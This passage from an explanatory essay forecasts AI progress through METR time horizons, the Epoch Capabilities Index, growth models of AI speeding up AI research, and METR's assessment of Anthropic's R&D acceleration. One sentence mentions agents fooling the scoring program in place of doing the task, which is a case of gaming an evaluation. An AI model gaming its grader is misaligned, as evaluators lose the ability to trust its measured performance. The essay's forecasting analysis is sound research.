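A pass could also be temporary. Larger models can keep improving on the same text for about three years, so a developer whose supply stopped growing in April 2025 might not hit the limit until the middle of 2028. If the supply stays flat and models are still improving at every kind of work in 2029, human text probably isn't what limits them. If they are improving only at mathematics and programming, a forecaster should move her dates for superintelligence later, because it has to cover virtually all tasks. She may not need to change her dates for AI that automates AI research.

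## Extrapolating measured ability

Computing power and data are only inputs, so some forecasters extrapolate what models can do instead. They need a measure that can keep rising for years, but Epoch AI finds that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, tend to saturate within one to three years. By then, the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Researchers have built two measures to last longer: the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

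### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

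METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours make it a two-hour task. AI agents then attempt each task about eight times, and a program marks the results. Finally, the researchers fit a curve for each model:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

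Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half. If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 12% chance of completing a 20-hour one.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance of completing every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

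### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 METR estimated the leading model's time horizon at about an hour. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and horizons had doubled about every seven months in between. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, AI would be able to do month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Progress since then has been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. Taken at face value, a rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months. At the old rate, the best models would have reached only about seven hours.

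The estimated doubling time depends on which models and tasks are included. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task suite to 228 tasks. For the period since the start of 2024, the old suite gave a doubling time of 109 days and the enlarged one gave 89.

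### How well the trend holds up

Kwa and colleagues tested their trend in several ways. They repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, which uses problems from real software projects, and found a shorter doubling time of about 70 days. However, the benchmark's time estimates may be too low for the easier problems, which would exaggerate the growth. They also rated tasks for "messiness", based on factors such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace.

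The most revealing check used a few changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to make these changes, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR's task lengths therefore reflect how long a task takes someone new to the project. By that ratio, a 27-hour task might take someone who knows the project between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

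ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For forecasting dates, an error in the horizons is much less serious than one in the doubling time. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast. One untested possibility is that METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too.

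A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among METR's tasks, those that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Today's models are well past the 2-to-30-minute range, but a trend fitted to models that crossed it may exaggerate how fast they were improving.

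### Why measurement is getting harder

To measure a horizon well, METR needs to time people on tasks that the best models often fail, which gets expensive when each attempt takes days. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

Weeks later, that suite was almost too easy to measure the strongest models. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also matter more when models fail so few tasks. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones.

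Because of the 12-hour result, Cotra, who now works at METR, conceded in Planned Obsolescence that her January forecasts were too low. She had predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The November figure of 27 hours suggests that her original forecast was about right, if the two sets of tasks are comparable.

The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but this can only help for a while. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold a year, so METR would need tasks ten times as long every year. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so human performance is also becoming less useful as a reference. And someone has to check suspicious runs by hand to see whether the agent fooled the scoring program instead of doing the task.

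### Extending the trend from 27 hours

The extrapolated time to reach a target length is the number of doublings needed from the current horizon of 27 hours, multiplied by the doubling time. A working month is 167 hours, about 6.2 times the current horizon. That is 2.6 doublings, or about nine months at 3.6 months each.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
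| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 3.6 years |
| 10,000 experts for ten years (2 × 10^8 hours) | 22.8 | 7 years | 13 years |

At the faster rate, counting from November 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in about September 2027 and year-long tasks in autumn 2028. It would reach the tasks in the last row, which take effort similar to that in DeepMind's bar for ASI, in late 2033 at the faster rate and in 2040 at the slower one.

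The last row deserves little weight, because total labour is not the same as task length. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. Much of what 10,000 experts do in a decade can also be done in parallel. Counting only the ten years each expert works would lower the target to 20,000 hours, which the trend would reach in less than three years. But that forecast would leave out the work of coordinating 10,000 people, which may be the hardest part and which METR's tasks barely test. METR (2026) points out that all the tasks in its suite were self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects involve collaboration.

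No one has tested an AI on a task anywhere near that size either. The target is seven million times the current horizon, and timing skilled humans on it would mean hiring 10,000 of them for ten years. The one-month figure is a modest extension of the data, but the seven-year figure requires extrapolating to a kind of task that METR has never measured.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale without using human time. Epoch AI can do this because many models have been tested on more than one of the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the statistics examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit the scores. Each benchmark also has its own steepness, which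 describes how quickly scores rise as models improve.

Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy test, model Y scores 90% on it and 20% on a hard one, and model Z takes only the hard test and scores 60%. On the easy test, the odds of success are 1 to 1 for X and 9 to 1 for Y. On the hard test, they are 1 to 4 for Y and 3 to 2 for Z. If both tests have a steepness of 1, the gap between two models is the difference between the natural logarithms of their odds on the same test. Y is then 2.2 units above X, and Z is 1.8 units above Y, so Z is 4 units above X even though X and Z never took the same test. Once models score near 100% on the easy test, the scale can continue on the hard one.

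Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defines the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount, but that amount differs between benchmarks.

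The index is useful for spotting changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, a score of 158.55, about 8.5 points more than GPT-5 scored seven months earlier. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and labs put more effort into reinforcement learning. METR's time horizons show a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

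The index is much less useful for predicting when a superintelligence could be built, because nobody knows what score one would get. A forecaster has to convert points into something concrete, which adds error. Between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, for instance, the index rose by 2.9 points while METR's estimate of the time horizon grew from 121 minutes to 214. That suggests the horizon doubles with every 3.6 points, but the error ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the true figure could be very different.

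### Tests that a computer can grade

Both measures are weighted towards tasks that a program can mark, because marking thousands of attempts by hand would be slow and costly. Such tasks are also easier to train models on, so the tests probably overstate models' general ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment.

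Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their models' performance on internal work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. The hours also aren't equivalent, since employees know their own projects, and METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as people who knew the code.

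A constant 33-fold gap would delay each date by five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the 3.6-month doubling time doesn't apply to real work. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, but companies' figures on real work deserve more attention than another point on the METR chart.

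### Succeeding half the time

Most jobs require a success rate above 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the ratio at about four. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would therefore reach 80% only on tasks of about five to seven hours. The 80% horizons double at nearly the same rate, so requiring 80% success delays each projected date by seven to nine months.

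The horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and the fitted curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or eight minutes for today's best models. Reaching 27 hours at 99% would then take 7.7 more doublings, or over two years. This is a guess, because nobody can measure such horizons properly yet. METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each band of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

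Retrying helps when someone can check the answer. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, give a 97% chance of at least one success. But GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts of the same kind probably wouldn't have solved them.

### An exponential or a faster curve

All the dates in the table assume that every doubling takes equally long, which makes growth exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR didn't try fitting an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, and it is almost impossible to tell from the early part of such a curve where it will level off.

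Measured ability could plausibly grow faster than this. Going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks requires new skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one, so later doublings could come more easily. AI that helps with AI research could also shorten the time between doublings. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it did historically.

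A slight bend in the trend makes a large difference to long forecasts. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. Month-long tasks still arrive in about nine months, and year-long tasks in 17 months instead of 22. But the 10,000-expert target arrives in 2.7 years instead of seven, and after exactly three years the horizon becomes infinite. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, month-long tasks take ten months and the 10,000-expert target takes 23 years. The data so far don't show which curve is right, because the curves are almost the same over the next few doublings.

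## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

One reason to expect later doublings to come faster is that AI can help build better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI is improving itself.

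Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may have to wait for something that intelligence can't supply. Whether progress speeds up depends on the relative size of these effects, so researchers have turned Good's argument into equations.

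### The growth equation

The simplest version is:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI's ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall speed. The exponent r measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, which gives exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

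The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 22 months | 14 years | Never |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 6 months | 7.5 years | After 15 years |
| 1.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years | After 3.4 years |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. He takes the singularity as a sign that the equation must stop holding before then.

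### What determines r

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make only 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, A's percentage growth rate halves by the time A has quadrupled.

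With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, so growth slows down. AI changes this by supplying the labour. Let A measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, and let C be the compute that a company devotes to research. The company then has the equivalent of CA researchers. Replacing L with CA gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, automating research raises r from 0.5 to 1.2. Ord points out that this is more an explosion of labour than of intelligence, because A measures efficiency. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

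The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that the number of researchers needed to keep up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, had grown more than 18-fold in the four decades from the early 1970s. That is about four doublings. Density doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of density. If chips had supplied their own researchers in proportion to their density, this return would have been high enough for r to exceed 1, which would favour an intelligence explosion. But chip progress also needed ever more expensive factories, which extra researchers alone wouldn't have built.

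### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The growth equation assumes that progress depends on A raised to some power. Ord replaces the power with any function f(A) and calculates how long A takes to reach infinity. Each small gain takes a time equal to its size divided by f(A), so the total time is:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

A singularity occurs only if this total is finite and f(A) stays positive. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is one unit of time. If f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the total is infinite.

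The total is also infinite for f(A) = A log A, even though A then grows faster than any exponential. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 3 × 10^16 after four. Exponential growth from the same start would reach only 109 by then. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Even slight duplication of work could prevent such growth, so Ord would consider the case little more than a curiosity if AI really improved continuously.

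### How long each generation takes

AI improves in steps, because developers have to build a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. Suppose A starts at 1 and doubles with every generation, and the first generation takes six months.

| Generation time | A reaches 8 | A reaches 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Always six months | 18 months | 60 months |
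| Half as long each time | 10.5 months | Just under 12 months |
| Half as long each time, but at least one month | 10.5 months | 17.5 months |

If each generation takes six months, A stays finite at every date, even if each generation squares A instead of doubling it, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, an infinite number fit into 12 months, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on adds up to 12. A would then pass every finite level within the year, even if each generation added only the same small amount. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar process in 1985, in which faster chips speed up the digital researchers who design the next chips.

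A singularity requires generation times to shrink quickly. If each generation takes six months divided by its number (6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on), the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

In the halving example, the tenth generation lasts less than nine hours, which is hard to imagine for anything that involves training a large model. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffolding in seconds, but each covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Designing better pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He therefore thinks that, by default, growth in an intelligence explosion would be faster than exponential but never infinite.

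This should give forecasters little reassurance, because in the table a one-month minimum removes the singularity but delays a thousandfold gain by less than six months. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would produce a decade of progress each year.

Burtsev also finds that the development cycle limits the speed of an explosion. He uses a reproduction number, similar to the one for an infectious disease, to compare the research productivity an improvement adds with the rate at which research gets harder. If this number is above 1, improvements amplify one another. If it is 2 and the development cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much the company spends.

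Rapid progress doesn't prove that the number is above 1, because heavy spending can produce it too. Measuring companies one at a time can also mislead. Suppose two companies each have a number of 0.7, and each passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other. Their combined number is 1.1, so improvements would amplify across the pair, although neither company could sustain this alone.

### What could cap the process

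Ord lists several ceilings at which growth could level off. They include the familiar limits on what any reasoner can know or predict, on silicon chips and on training data. He adds that the solar system has only one star, that the best possible neural network may perform far worse than the best possible use of the same compute, and that limitations in the first AI may stall the process early. Limits in the data, the algorithms or the first system matter most for a forecast, because any of them might stop an intelligence explosion before it reached superintelligence.

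### Does r exceed 1?

Nobody has measured λ and β separately for AI research, but researchers can estimate λ divided by β, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does. During a period of steady growth, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It shows how many doublings of efficiency each doubling of effort buys. (Some papers call this ratio r as well, which makes their figures easy to misread.)

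Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared progress in several areas of AI software with growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. If so, AI that fully automated AI research could produce dramatically better AI within months, even without more chips.

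Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published estimates:

| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several areas of software (Eth and Davidson) | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and a co-author) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (a separate study) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
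| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Tadepalli's own estimate of the ratio is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold. As with effective compute, the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. The ratio would be about 2.1 if efficiency grew sixfold a year, and 0.6 if it grew 1.7-fold.

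Jones's model also has an odd implication. Tadepalli points out that if only the total amount of research labour matters, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the work it does per unit of compute.

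An intelligence explosion needs both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate capability growth. In the central case, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The resulting return of 3.45 is well above the threshold of 1. Efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. The conditions on capability and efficiency both held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. The simulations only reflect the spread of the published evidence, so Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an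 explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency growth mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. In their data, multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute. For the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point must raise AI research productivity by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). Engineers' reported speed-ups, interpreted generously, suggest an increase of about 9% per point.

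That suggests AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though the feedback is getting stronger, according to the paper. The paper also describes how a temporary spurt could be mistaken for an explosion. If AI speeds up only one part of training, overall progress stalls once the other parts account for most of the cost. For example, a program that already uses half a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

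### Whether experiments need more compute

The estimates so far mostly consider research labour, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a million AI researchers share the chips that a thousand people used, most may be waiting for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace research compute.

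If σ is above 1, careful thought can largely make up for missing experiments, and the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts. For example, if labour and compute are equally important, λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r falls from 1.2 to 0.85. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour only doubles it. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

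One study estimated σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the estimate was based on how far the companies shifted from staff towards compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. When the study allowed for experiments getting bigger as the leading models do, the estimate fell to −0.10, effectively zero, which means extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

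The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the staff figures include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, which in effect holds the number of large experiments constant. Even the optimistic estimate depends on how compute prices are calculated, and another method lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold.

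Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. That doesn't help if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models, because those models grow as efficiency improves. Researchers could avoid this problem by learning from smaller experiments. If a test a thousandth of the size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, and AI might get better at choosing and interpreting such tests. But small tests can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining methods have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, so some of the best ideas may show their value only in large runs.

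The argument gives a good reason to expect less than the simplest models predict, but it doesn't establish a hard ceiling. It also assumes a fixed supply of chips, while total compute is still growing quickly.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad and say that sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind produced by an r above 1, is a strong assumption. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that such a claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

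One of Thorstad's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. But β already allows for this, and on most of the central estimates AI labour grows fast enough to compensate, by a small margin. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since the slowest essential step can hold back the whole process. Tadepalli's model includes one such bottleneck, the tasks that still need people, and an explosion remains possible in it. The compute needed for experiments is a more serious bottleneck, and nobody has a decisive answer to it.

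Another of his reasons is physical limits. They rule out endless growth, but they are far enough away that an explosion could happen first.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Ord replies that this depends on how performance is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Switching to a logarithmic scale can't create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

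Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that such growth would last. But how soon superintelligence arrives can depend as much on the initial speed of growth as on whether r exceeds 1. Suppose, as an illustration, that superintelligence needs software 100 times as efficient as the first AI that can take over AI research, and that efficiency first doubles in two months, about four times the recent pace. With an r of 1.1, the 100-fold gain takes 11 months. With an r of 0.9, there is no explosion, but the gain still takes only 16 months. With an r of 0.5, it takes 3.6 years, only slightly less than the 4.2 years it would take if efficiency kept tripling every year.

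## Measuring how far AI already speeds up AI research

Researchers can already try to measure how fast such growth would start, because AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. The most detailed public attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

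### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work but did not pay it.

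The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it assumed task difficulty was distributed, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

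The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Adding models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists METR's two possible explanations for that gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

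Most of the METR team estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of about two, though they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The old rate may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and the benchmarks are getting too easy for Anthropic's models. The estimate surprised some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

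METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, but it thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

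AI mostly helps people do AI research. METR found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, calling it "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, forecasts and the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. METR could still disclose which conclusions depended on the redacted material.

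Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the point that matters most for forecasts. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, which gives it some reason to be gentle. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

But Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. According to Brinsa, the company said publicly in August that the speed-up was significant but less than twofold. Its private report gave a central estimate just below twofold, and METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had by July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning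 threshold.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up in labour

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because their labour is only one input to progress. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra's first step separates training compute from better algorithms, which Anthropic sometimes calls "compute multipliers". Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms supplied two thirds of the old progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast, or 2.2 times if AI explains only 80% of the acceleration. She uses a range of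 2 to 3. This step assumes that training compute stayed on its old trend, which METR's evidence supports, and that scores on the index fairly measure effective compute.

The second step goes from algorithms to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on trend, doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. This assumes that extra labour can substitute moderately well for experiments. If substitution were much harder, as in the earlier example where unlimited labour only doubled research effort, labour alone couldn't have produced the observed speed-up.

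The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which raises Cotra's figure to perhaps 10. She gives no exact calculation, but an example shows why the increase could be that large. Suppose algorithms have improved at twice the old speed for six months. They are now six months ahead of schedule, so the next idea is as hard to find as it would otherwise have been six months later. If Anthropic's staff had been growing 2.4-fold a year and its experiment compute threefold, it would by then have had 1.55 times as many people and 1.73 times as many chips to work on that idea. AI would have to make up for not having them yet, and multiplying the original factor of four by 1.55 and 1.73 gives about 11.

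The result depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If algorithms had improved at three times the old speed for those six months, the same calculation would give a factor of 65, far higher than any figure Anthropic's staff have reported. Either the true speed-up is near the bottom of Cotra's range, or something besides AI labour contributed a lot.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. This is not the same as giving each researcher nine assistants.

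### What researchers report

Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12-fold in October, close to Cotra's 10. That figure comes from informal Slack polls answered by emoji reaction, which METR treats as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found the results of little use for judging the risk, because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

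Output is an unreliable measure of the speedup. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives an example of how honest people could overstate how much AI speeds up their work. He wrote a review of METR's assessment in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold speed-up. But that was one burst of work, and he doesn't think the figure applies to everything he does. He also suspects that people who happily report being "12 times" as productive would hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

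Tadepalli prefers to ask what researchers would give up to keep their AI. He had earlier found that a sevenfold speed-up would be enough to explain most of the acceleration. A speed-up that large implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best models. The 98% figure assumes that working seven times faster is worth having 49 times as many staff, since people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

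OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same method, that is a speed-up of only about 1.3. This slightly understates AI's effect because it leaves out what GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher than 1.3 but far below 7.

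### More chips for experiments

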